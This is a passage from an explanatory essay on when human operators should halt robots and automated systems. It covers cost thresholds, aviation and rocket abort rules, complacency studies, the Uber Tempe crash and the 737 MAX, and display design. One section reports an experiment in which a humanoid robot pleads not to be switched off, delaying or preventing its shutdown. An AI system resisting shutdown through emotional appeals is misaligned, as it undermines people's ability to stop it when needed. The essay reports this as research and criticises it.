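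*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how the penalties for errors and for deferring affect whether a robot should act on its own prediction or defer to a fallback. When the penalty for an error was small compared with the penalty for deferring, the best policy was to act every time. When it was 20 times as large, the best policy was to defer whenever the robot's uncertainty score, which could run up to 1, exceeded 0.236. The calculation gives deferring a fixed penalty and ignores failures of the fallback, so it would not suit a robot that might fall over when it stopped.

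### The last useful moment to stop

Waiting often gives the operator more information. If the warehouse robot backs up a metre and then points its camera at the floor, a spill becomes a more likely explanation. The experienced operators in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study gave the robot more time before intervening, which was reasonable because a stuck robot there lost only time. But a robot heading for something keeps moving while the operator watches, and eventually stopping it no longer prevents the loss.

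Suppose the warehouse robot is backing towards a rack 6 metres away at 1.5 metres per second. With the delay and braking rate used earlier, it travels about 0.9 metres after the operator presses the button. To stop it before it hits the rack, the operator has to decide and press the button within about 3.4 seconds.

In practice, a late stop may still soften the impact. As time passes, R rises towards L and the halting threshold rises with it. The next table keeps the other invented costs the same.

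| R, loss that remains after a halt | Threshold, warehouse robot | Threshold, two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 2% | 42% |
| 15,000 | 4% | 62% |
| 19,000 | 17% | 89% |
| 19,900 | 67% | 99% |

When stopping a robot does little harm, it remains worthwhile until almost the end of the task, so an operator who has hesitated to stop the warehouse robot should still press the button. With the two-legged robot, a late stop usually can't prevent the loss and makes the robot fall as well.

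The last useful moment to intervene may pass before anything looks wrong. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of each simulated robot every few steps, then restarted it many times from each saved point to see whether it could still succeed. One policy failed 66 times on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of those failures included a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of finishing if it carried on. The last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, it typically did so 34 steps after that point, so an operator who waited for the drop would have intervened too late.

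That moment can depend on the response. Another response tested was a scripted recovery in which the robot froze, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, and drew back before trying again. With this script, 33 of the 66 failures had a point from which the robot would probably recover, typically as late as step 64. But the script made recovery less likely for the weakened policies, so even a short interruption can do harm.

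Reversibility matters for the same reason. The operator can keep watching if someone can easily undo the action later. But if the robot is about to tip out a box of glassware, stopping it is only useful before the glasses start to slide.

### Slowing down to look

An operator can let the robot continue, halt it, or, when unsure, slow it down and look. Doctors have a similar set of options in a medical model from 1980. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the model, which has two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor does nothing, above the higher one the doctor treats the patient, and in between the doctor orders a test.

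If the warehouse robot slows to half speed, the operator has 7.6 seconds instead of 3.4 before it is too late for a stop to help. Any collision would also have a quarter of the energy, which lowers L. While the operator checks the floor, the robot does less work that someone will have to undo.

Information is worth this delay only if it might change the decision. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which a robot can act on its own diagnosis of a failure or first ask a person who answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

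Slowing down is not always possible, for example when a two-legged robot needs its speed to keep its balance mid-step.

### Rejecting a take-off

Nobody can work through these formulas in three seconds. Pilots have the same problem when something goes wrong during take-off, so they rely on a decision speed, called V1, known beforehand. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop the aircraft and still stay on the runway. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, stresses in its guide for pilots that they must decide before V1, because a pilot who is going to stop must already be starting to do so at that speed. After V1, pilots should continue unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

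Pilots have fewer acceptable reasons to stop as an aircraft speeds up for take-off. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1* (van Es, 2010) explains that some airlines and manufacturers tell pilots to stop for any fault up to about 80 or 100 knots. From there to V1, pilots should stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling. Most modern aircraft also suppress some warnings during the high-speed part of take-off so that a minor fault doesn't prompt a dangerous stop.

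The FAA guide covers 97 cases up to 2003 in which an aircraft ran off the end of the runway after a rejected take-off. Fifty-seven were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. Pilots began to stop after V1 in 55% of the 97 cases, and the aircraft could have continued its take-off in about 52%. Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the pilot began to stop after V1, and judged that the pilot should have continued in 44% of the later cases (1994 to 2008). Both collections leave out late stops that ended harmlessly, so they cannot show how often a late stop is a mistake.

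In one of van Es's examples, a captain taking off from Frankfurt heard a bang, felt severe vibration and decided that the aircraft was not safe to fly. The aircraft stopped on the runway, and a burst tyre turned out to be the cause. The captain said afterwards that he had never felt such strong vibration in an aircraft. Like an operator watching a robot, he had to judge something unfamiliar at a critical moment.

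A similar rule for the two-legged robot might tell its operator to halt it for any suspicious action on level ground, but on the ramp only if it was about to hit someone. An important difference is that manufacturers have to show that an aircraft can complete its take-off after an engine fails at the worst moment, whereas nobody can give the same assurance about a learned policy that is doing something unfamiliar. V1 also depends on a runway of known length, but the last useful moment to stop a robot changes whenever someone walks into the aisle.

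### Ending a rocket's flight

A rocket that strays from its course may threaten people on the ground, so a safety system can end the flight, for example by destroying the rocket or shutting off its engines. Under FAA rules, a launch operator needs this ability unless it can show that the expected harm from a failure is low enough or that the rocket is reliable enough.

Engineers set flight abort limits before launch. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) calls for limits that allow for delays in hardware, software and communications, and for the time a safety officer takes to decide. It also covers how long a flight may continue without valid tracking data, and includes the principle that an abort should never increase the risk.

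As with the robot limits described earlier, the officer only has to see that the rocket has crossed a limit, not work out what is wrong with it. The rules also show why a limit has to be set some distance before the danger. On the earlier figures, the warehouse robot travels 3.1 metres while its operator notices a problem and stops it, so the operator's limit should be at least that far from the forklift lane. For an automatic sensor, 0.9 metres would be enough. With a similar limit on missing data, a remote operator would know how long to wait when the video freezes.

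The comparison works less well when robots share a space with people. A launch operator can choose a route that keeps the rocket away from most people and draw its limits on a map, but a warehouse robot may work within reach of a worker, with no fixed line between them. Ending a rocket's flight is also a clear choice because it sacrifices an expensive machine to protect lives, while a robot's operator more often has to weigh a late delivery against a broken shelf.

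### Stopping an assembly line

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord when they notice a problem, but the line usually doesn't stop at once. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a numbered lamp shows a supervisor where to go, and the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point where everyone has finished the current job. If the supervisor and the worker solve the problem before then, the line doesn't stop. Another Lean Blog article (2026) says they have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, and that most problems are over by then.

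This arrangement makes C very small, so workers can act on a slight suspicion. Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week, and he attributed the low number to mistrust between workers and managers. C may therefore feel large to the person who has to use the stop, even if it is small on paper.

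Robots could have a similar control that tells them to stop at the next good place and call someone. The two-legged robot would walk to the top of the ramp before stopping. If a needless halt on level ground cost only $500, and halting a real error there still left a loss of $1,500, the threshold for halting would be under 3%, instead of 42% on the ramp. An operator who suspects a 14% chance of error should then let the robot leave the ramp and halt it immediately afterwards.

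A delayed stop can only supplement the emergency stop, because a robot that is about to hit someone cannot wait until its task ends. On an assembly line, a car with a half-fitted seatbelt can safely travel a few more metres before the line stops. Pulling the cord there also brings help within seconds, while a remote operator may have nobody near the robot to send.

### "When in doubt, stop"

For a machine that stands safely without power, the threshold for stopping is so low that the easily remembered rule "when in doubt, stop" is nearly right. Hoshi and Sugimoto reached the same conclusion about production machines.

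The most obvious objection to the rule is that some stops do harm. With the invented figures, an operator following the rule would stop the two-legged robot on the ramp, making it fall, because of a suspicion that was wrong 86% of the time. Operators of such robots need a different rule until designers give the robots a gentler stop.

Caution can also greatly reduce the time a machine works on its own. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) tested AI models as supervisors of a chemical process. The main version kept the process running in all 39 test episodes, even without checks on its proposals. Adding a cautious rule for handing control to a human operator cut the share of time that the AI managed alone from 100% to 41%. That may be justified where an error could cause an explosion, but it leaves the operator with most of the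 work.

People may also learn to ignore alarms if a robot often halts needlessly. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels and uses software to predict failures. In simulation, the software detected at least 99.3% of failures. In physical models of the vessels, the predicted risk also rose during successful runs, often passing the 50% warning threshold. The paper warns that this could add to the operator's work or cause needless withdrawals of the wire, and does not consider automatic withdrawal proven safe.

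The halting rule can include this effect. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, an operator who halted the warehouse robot at every unfamiliar action would catch 80 errors and make 495 needless halts, at a direct cost of $99,000. If those needless halts led people to ignore half of the real errors, the 40 missed errors would cost an extra $19,000 each, or $760,000 in all. That adds about $1,500 to the cost of each needless halt and raises the threshold for halting from 1% to about 8%. An action with a 14% chance of being an error would still justify a halt, but one with a 4% chance, the figure for the more capable robot, no longer would.

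Operators may not know the real values of C, L and R. Doctors have the same difficulty. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that they have no agreed way to set a treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure it. But rough values are often enough. If a needless halt of the warehouse robot cost ten times as much as assumed, the threshold would be about 10%, and a 14% suspicion would still justify halting it. The decision is harder for the two-legged robot, whose threshold would fall from 42% to 21% if L were $40,000 instead of $20,000, and rise to 73% if L were $12,000. An operator with a 50% suspicion would need a better estimate of L to decide whether to halt it.

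Averages also don't show who bears each loss. The warehouse's owner pays for a needless halt, but a missed one may injure a colleague behind the robot. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight rules* for experimental suborbital rockets require the operator to abort a flight that would endanger the public, whatever the rocket is worth. A warehouse can similarly require a halt whenever the robot might hit someone, and let the operator weigh the losses when only property and time are at stake.

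## Why people stop too late, too early or not at all

A halting rule only helps an operator who is watching the robot, recognises that something is wrong and is willing to press the button. Experiments and accident investigations show that even experienced people who know the machine well often fall short on each of these.

### Attention fades when failures are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on vigilance studies, which measure how long people can watch for something that seldom happens. Even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults unaided and need an automatic alarm with a sound. But someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working, which happens even more rarely.

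A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If the warehouse robot's gripper is slowly wearing out, the controller may squeeze a little harder each day, and the operator sees nothing odd until a box falls. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail in obvious ways.

Psychologists use the term "complacency" for checking an automated system too little, usually because it has seldom failed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. Participants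 with the constant routine caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed. Other participants, who only had to monitor, caught missed malfunctions very efficiently.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, likewise found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. So an operator who also fills in delivery forms is more likely to miss the robot backing away from its box. Taking away the forms would help for a while, but the operator would then be watching a screen where very little happens, and would reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

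A more reliable robot can be safer overall even though its operator pays less attention, as long as attention doesn't fall too far. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot performs 480 actions in a shift and gets 1% of them wrong. Its operator catches 80% of these roughly five errors and misses about one per shift. If a better robot makes a tenth as many errors but its operator catches only 30% of them, the operator misses about one every three shifts. Missed errors then fall by about two-thirds, while the robot's error rate falls by 90%.

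### Practising with faults

Bainbridge advises against making a machine fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't work well either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Exposing people to faults during training is more promising. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice significantly more thoroughly afterwards, but some still followed false advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty aid or to do nothing because the aid has raised no alarm. The two findings are compatible if people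 check more often after seeing the machine fail, but not after merely working with it for longer.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that describing errors as "over-reliance" can lead to poor remedies. If an operator misses a hazard because an alarm did not sound, a manager may conclude that the operator trusted the machine too much and order more training. But several mechanisms can produce the same mistake, and training addresses only some of them. For example, an operator may look at a reading that contradicts the silent alarm without taking it in.

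Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach people how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar situations. For the warehouse robot, that might mean practising slowing it down before looking for an explanation. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

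### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the operator and the car did in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

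| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 70 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, giving a clear view of the road ahead | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking | About to look up |
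| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving ends | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

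The car's software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

When the software finally detected the emergency, a deliberate delay prevented it from braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make an impact less severe. By then, braking could no longer prevent the collision.

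So in an emergency the car's design relied on an operator who was herself relying on the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of complacency. She was also deliberately breaking Uber's rules by watching television at the wheel, but the problem seems to have been wider than one careless employee. Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The company had also rewarded this operator for her performance, and nobody appears to have looked at the videos from the camera that faced her.

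Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A tablet had simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events, and having one person per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in braking system, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system may have done less well, but it would have kept monitoring the road while the safety driver watched television.

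When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's system on and put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Operators could spend at most four hours of a shift in that seat and had to take a break after two. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight. But Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, too little driving to show how well the measures worked. Two hours without a break is also four times Bainbridge's limit, though a city street offers more to look at than a control panel. And the second person may not be a fully independent check on the first, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

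### Recognising an unfamiliar movement

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were paying attention but did not respond as the designers had assumed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots reversed the adjustment with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

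Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the tail's movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail. US certification guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing also had pilots test the failure in a simulator, where they felt the nose drop and saw a wheel beside them turn as the tail moved.

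But the simulator tests reproduced only the movement, not the sensor fault that might cause it. In the real aircraft, that fault also made the captain's controls shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to explain several problems at once, and it was not obvious which to deal with first.

Three crews met this combination, because another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault.

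| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several movements, then switched off the motor. Switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, but not the last few completely | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Apparently switched off the motor, but with the tail still pushing the nose down. Later apparently switched it back on, and MCAS activated again. | Crashed |

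None of the crews began the procedure at the first movement, although Boeing had assumed they would. The crew that landed worked out the problem partly by switching the motor back on and watching what happened, which would have been dangerous with less height or time. The Ethiopian crew appear to have found the right control, but using it did not undo what MCAS had already done. Similarly, halting the warehouse robot after it has pinned someone against a rack does not free the person.

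Improving the written instructions was not enough either. In November 2018, after the first crash, the US aviation regulator ordered a revised flight manual that described the signs of the fault and told pilots to leave the motor switched off for the rest of the flight. The second crash happened four months later. Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

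The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might trigger when they assume how pilots will respond, and that aircraft help pilots see which action is most urgent. It did not test how much either change would help. A robot maker could easily apply the first recommendation. If a failed wheel sensor can make the warehouse robot reverse without reason, it may also trigger warnings about the robot's position, route and load. A test in which the robot reverses without those warnings would make the operator seem faster to respond than they would be in the aisle.

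### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from an automated car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking at something else. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

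The Tempe operator's earlier response time is consistent with that average. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that automated driving was ending, and she took control three seconds later. The final alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could not have responded in time even at her earlier speed.

The earlier calculation for the warehouse robot allowed the operator 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button. If the operator needed 2.7 seconds, the robot would travel 4.9 metres before it stopped, instead of 3.1. The comparison with drivers is rough. Pressing a button is simpler than steering a car. However, drivers in these studies usually received a request to take over, while a robot that does something unfamiliar may give no signal.

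People who respond quickly may also respond poorly. Bainbridge describes process operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks this knowledge. Their manual skills may also have faded, so they may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the strange results come from the machine or from their own commands.

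Her advice depends on how fast a failure develops. An operator who has several minutes can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. With less time, a well-practised response can "buy time". If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable enough and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For the warehouse robot, the well-practised response could be a pause.

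### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

People may also fail to stop a robot because they assume it is doing the right thing. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, a robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them it did this badly, for example by going to the wrong room first. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot, now lit up as an emergency guide, pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the door the participant had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it make a mistake minutes earlier.

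Only about 13 people had seen the mistake, so the true rate of following could be as low as roughly 75%. The participants may also have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger, so following the robot seemed safe. The rear exit was also a plausible way out. In small follow-up trials, the robot made more obvious errors during the emergency. More people then doubted it, but some still obeyed when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

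People may follow a robot they don't trust. Slides published by the National Academies in 2021 distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behavior, and note that the two are often weakly correlated. Asking operators how much they trust a robot may therefore reveal little about whether they would stop it. Watching them in a drill where the robot goes wrong would be a better test, and the Georgia Tech experiment suggests including smoke, noise or some other pressure.

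### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting people from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 people completed tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of these people left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent.

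Participants hesitated longest when a previously businesslike robot suddenly pleaded with them. The researchers suggested that the plea clashed with participants' impression of the robot. If so, a plea from a warehouse robot that normally never talks about itself might delay its operator more than one from a chatty robot.

Participants in the experiment had a free choice and no reason to switch the robot off, so leaving it on was not a failure to stop it when needed. Someone who saw the robot about to hit a colleague would presumably hesitate less. But even a short delay matters when a robot is moving, and designers can easily avoid this one by not programming robots to plead. A robot can still tell people useful facts, such as "I am holding a load", but this should not delay the stop.

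### Stopping too soon

Some operators take over from machines that are working properly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this to skill, which gives people status and the confidence that they can cope if the automation fails. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

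False alarms are a common reason people ignore automation or switch it off. The National Academies slides call this the "cry wolf" effect. Seeing automation make mistakes can also make people reject it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

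This seems to contradict the evacuation experiment, in which an earlier mistake made no visible difference, but the situations were different. The forecasters had time to think and an alternative they understood, while the people in the smoke had to act quickly and had only the robot offering help. An operator may likewise take over too readily when nothing is urgent and defer to the same robot in an emergency. The tunnel study's novices, who stepped in early without clearly improving the result, were not under that kind of pressure.

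Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent the car from stopping needlessly, and it shows the risk of solving that problem by delaying every stop. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but this was at a new, lower speed, and better pedestrian detection may also have helped.

Uber also collected evidence on needless takeovers. After an operator took control, the tablet showed two icons for 10 seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and the other for a non-urgent takeover, usually because the car had done something unusual. A warehouse could ask its operators the same question after each stop, then tell them what the robot had been doing. An operator who learned that the robot had backed away from a real spill might wait a little longer next time. This feedback would need testing to see whether it reduces needless stops without causing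 operators to miss necessary ones.

### Novices, short sessions and real work

Most of the experiments used people with little experience of the machine and lasted at most a couple of hours. We could reasonably expect professionals who work with a robot every day to do better, because they know how it usually behaves, have practised stopping it and may lose their jobs if it hurts someone.

Experience does not seem to protect people much against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners. The 737 MAX crews were airline pilots. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, some of it with dummies that moved like pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode.

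Short experiments may make people look more attentive than they are at work. Researchers must fit several failures into an hour or two to have anything to measure, so participants soon learn to expect them. Uber's cars, by contrast, had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. An operator who has watched a robot deliver boxes for months without trouble has much less reason to expect a failure in the next minute than a participant who has just seen three.

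Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators seldom study shifts in which an operator noticed a problem and dealt with it. The earlier Lion Air flight is known mainly because the next one crashed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in human behaviour is an asset as well as a source of error, and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. The crew of that earlier flight supports this argument, because they saved the aircraft by trying things until they understood the fault, while other trained pilots facing a similar fault did not.

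Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, judged that the problems Bainbridge had described were still unresolved, despite decades of research and many accident investigations. For robots, it would help to record the stops that prevented harm as carefully as the accidents. Without those records, nobody can calculate what share of wrong actions operators catch, or tell whether shorter monitoring shifts and better training have raised that share.

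## What the operator sees, and how late

An alert, well-trained operator can still make the wrong choice if the screen omits important information or shows it too late. When the warehouse robot puts its box down and backs away, the operator needs to know what it is doing and why, what it will do next, its confidence level, and how much time is left to stop it.

### From noticing to predicting

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might perceive that the box is on the floor without comprehending that the robot has detected a spill. Another might know about the spill but fail to project that the robot will reverse into the forklift lane.

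In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used these levels to sort what a machine should display. In their agent transparency model, level 1 covers the machine's goal, state and current plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

| Question | Level in Chen's model | What the warehouse robot's screen could show |
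|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | 1 | "Box set down, reversing" |
| Why? | 2 | "Wet floor detected ahead" |
| What will it do next? | 1 for the plan, 3 for the expected result | A line on the map to its next stopping place |
| How sure is it? | 3 | "Wet floor: 60% likely" |
| How long is left to stop it? | Not covered directly | A countdown to the last useful moment |

The time left to press the button depends on the operator's reactions and the robot's brakes as well as the robot's plans, so a designer who followed the model alone could leave that time out. In the earlier example of the robot backing towards a rack, the operator had about 3.4 seconds, which few people could work out from a video feed.

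### What draws an operator's attention

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), a study at Aalborg University in Denmark, tested a simple piece of level 1 information, an icon marking each robot that had left its path. The 21 people in the analysis, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots following routes on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to veer off at a 15-degree angle. Six seconds later it either returned to its route or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half of the sessions, a list beside the map showed a warning icon for each straying robot.

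The icons helped most with six robots. The median number of complete stops per session fell from two to zero, and participants redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, participants were about one second faster, and the number of stops did not change significantly.

However, more than half of the participants said that with warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with each warning. Nobody tracked their eyes, so these are only their own accounts, but they point to a weakness that the experiment could not measure, because every straying robot triggered a warning and someone who watched only the list missed nothing. If the warehouse robot's software mistakes glare for a spill, it may not raise an alarm, and an operator who has stopped looking at the map will not notice the robot reversing.

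Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself, so that people could see each one alongside the robot's surroundings. Another wanted a prediction of how likely a straying robot was to recover, which would be level 3 information. Bahodi and colleagues did not test either idea, but they describe an earlier experiment by Breslow and colleagues that came closer to level 3. In that experiment, software predicted when a supervisor was likely to be too late to save a drone from damage and alerted the supervisor. The alerts improved performance when they were timely but lost their usefulness when they came late.

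Participants also rated the robots' automation as more capable when they were watching six robots than when they were watching three. The total number of errors was the same in both cases, so each of the six went wrong less often. Busy participants also gave the robots more time to recover, sometimes because they hadn't noticed the problem. An operator can therefore come to trust a fleet more just because they have less time to watch each robot.

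Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of twelve people with no experience of the system. Each person watched eight minutes of recorded video of two wheeled robots with arms, which were doing chores or searching a hallway. The video showed views from the ceiling and from each robot's head and gripper. The researchers scored each kind of activity by dividing its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the time. If gripping took up 10% of the time but attracted 20% of the glances, it would score 2.

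Precise movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. This is a problem in the warehouse because driving is the dangerous part of the robot's unfamiliar action. An operator may watch the gripper closely as it releases the box, then look at another robot just as this one starts to reverse.

The experiment also offers some evidence about level 2. Participants watched steadily when they could tell what a robot was trying to do, but became passive when they couldn't. One was bored by a stuck robot until the robot seemed to find a new object. People may therefore look away from an unfamiliar action when they most need to watch it. A short line of text giving the robot's current goal might hold their attention. The robot could go further and generate an explanation, but that can also be wrong.

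The findings are tentative because participants had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked. They also had nothing to stop or correct, and each watched a different pair of videos. Participants agreed modestly overall about which actions drew their attention, but those watching the same kind of scene agreed more, so a layout that works for a kitchen may not work for a hallway.

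### Paths, pictures and replays

Seeing a robot's planned path lets an operator compare it with what the robot is doing. The straying robots in the Aalborg experiment were noticeable on the map because their routes were already drawn there. Firefighters who helped researchers design a drone system in 2020 wanted to see both where a drone had been and where it was going.

But a robot can follow a bad plan exactly. If the warehouse robot mistakes glare for a spill, it will plan a path backwards and follow it. Showing the planned path on the screens in the tunnel study did not help most operators notice the robot's late wrong turn. The display would have been more informative if it had also marked the short tunnel that the robot had rejected. For a learned policy, the displayed path may also cover only the next second or two before the policy computes a new one.

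A processed view, such as a map with labelled shapes for people and shelves, shows the operator only what the robot's software has detected. Raw video shows everything in the camera's view, including objects the software missed, but the operator can't tell from it what the software has detected. Someone watching raw video from the Cruise car's side camera might have seen the woman's legs, which a map of detected objects would have left out.

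Raw video and the software's processed view are most useful together, with the software's labels drawn over the video. The operator can then see a "wet floor" label on concrete that looks dry, or a person with no outline around them. Either mismatch suggests an error, and the operator can spot it without knowing how the controller works. If a weak connection carries only the processed view, the operator should know that the raw video is missing.

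A replay can help an operator who looked at the screen too late to see what happened. In *Attune*, participants could replay the video from five seconds before a glance to half a second after it, to help explain why they had looked away. Some found this useful, but one couldn't tell whether it helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues used replays to study attention after the event, and did not test whether replays help someone supervise a moving robot.

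The robot also keeps moving while the operator watches a replay. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels another 7.5 metres during a five-second replay, which is further than the distance to the rack. The controls could therefore pause the robot, or at least slow it, whenever someone opens a replay, although that would be a poor default for a humanoid on a ramp.

The wording of an alarm matters because it is often the first thing the operator reads. "Warning: robot 4" requires them to find the robot and work out the problem. "Robot 4 reversing, box left in aisle, wet floor reported" gives them that information, and "reported" reminds them that the robot may be mistaken. The Aalborg icons distinguished only between normal, straying and stopped robots, so the experiment did not test longer messages. Movement can also help people notice an alarm. In a simulated air traffic control task that Bahodi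 and colleagues describe, an animated box attracted people's attention without making them lose track of their main work.

### The school bus in Austin

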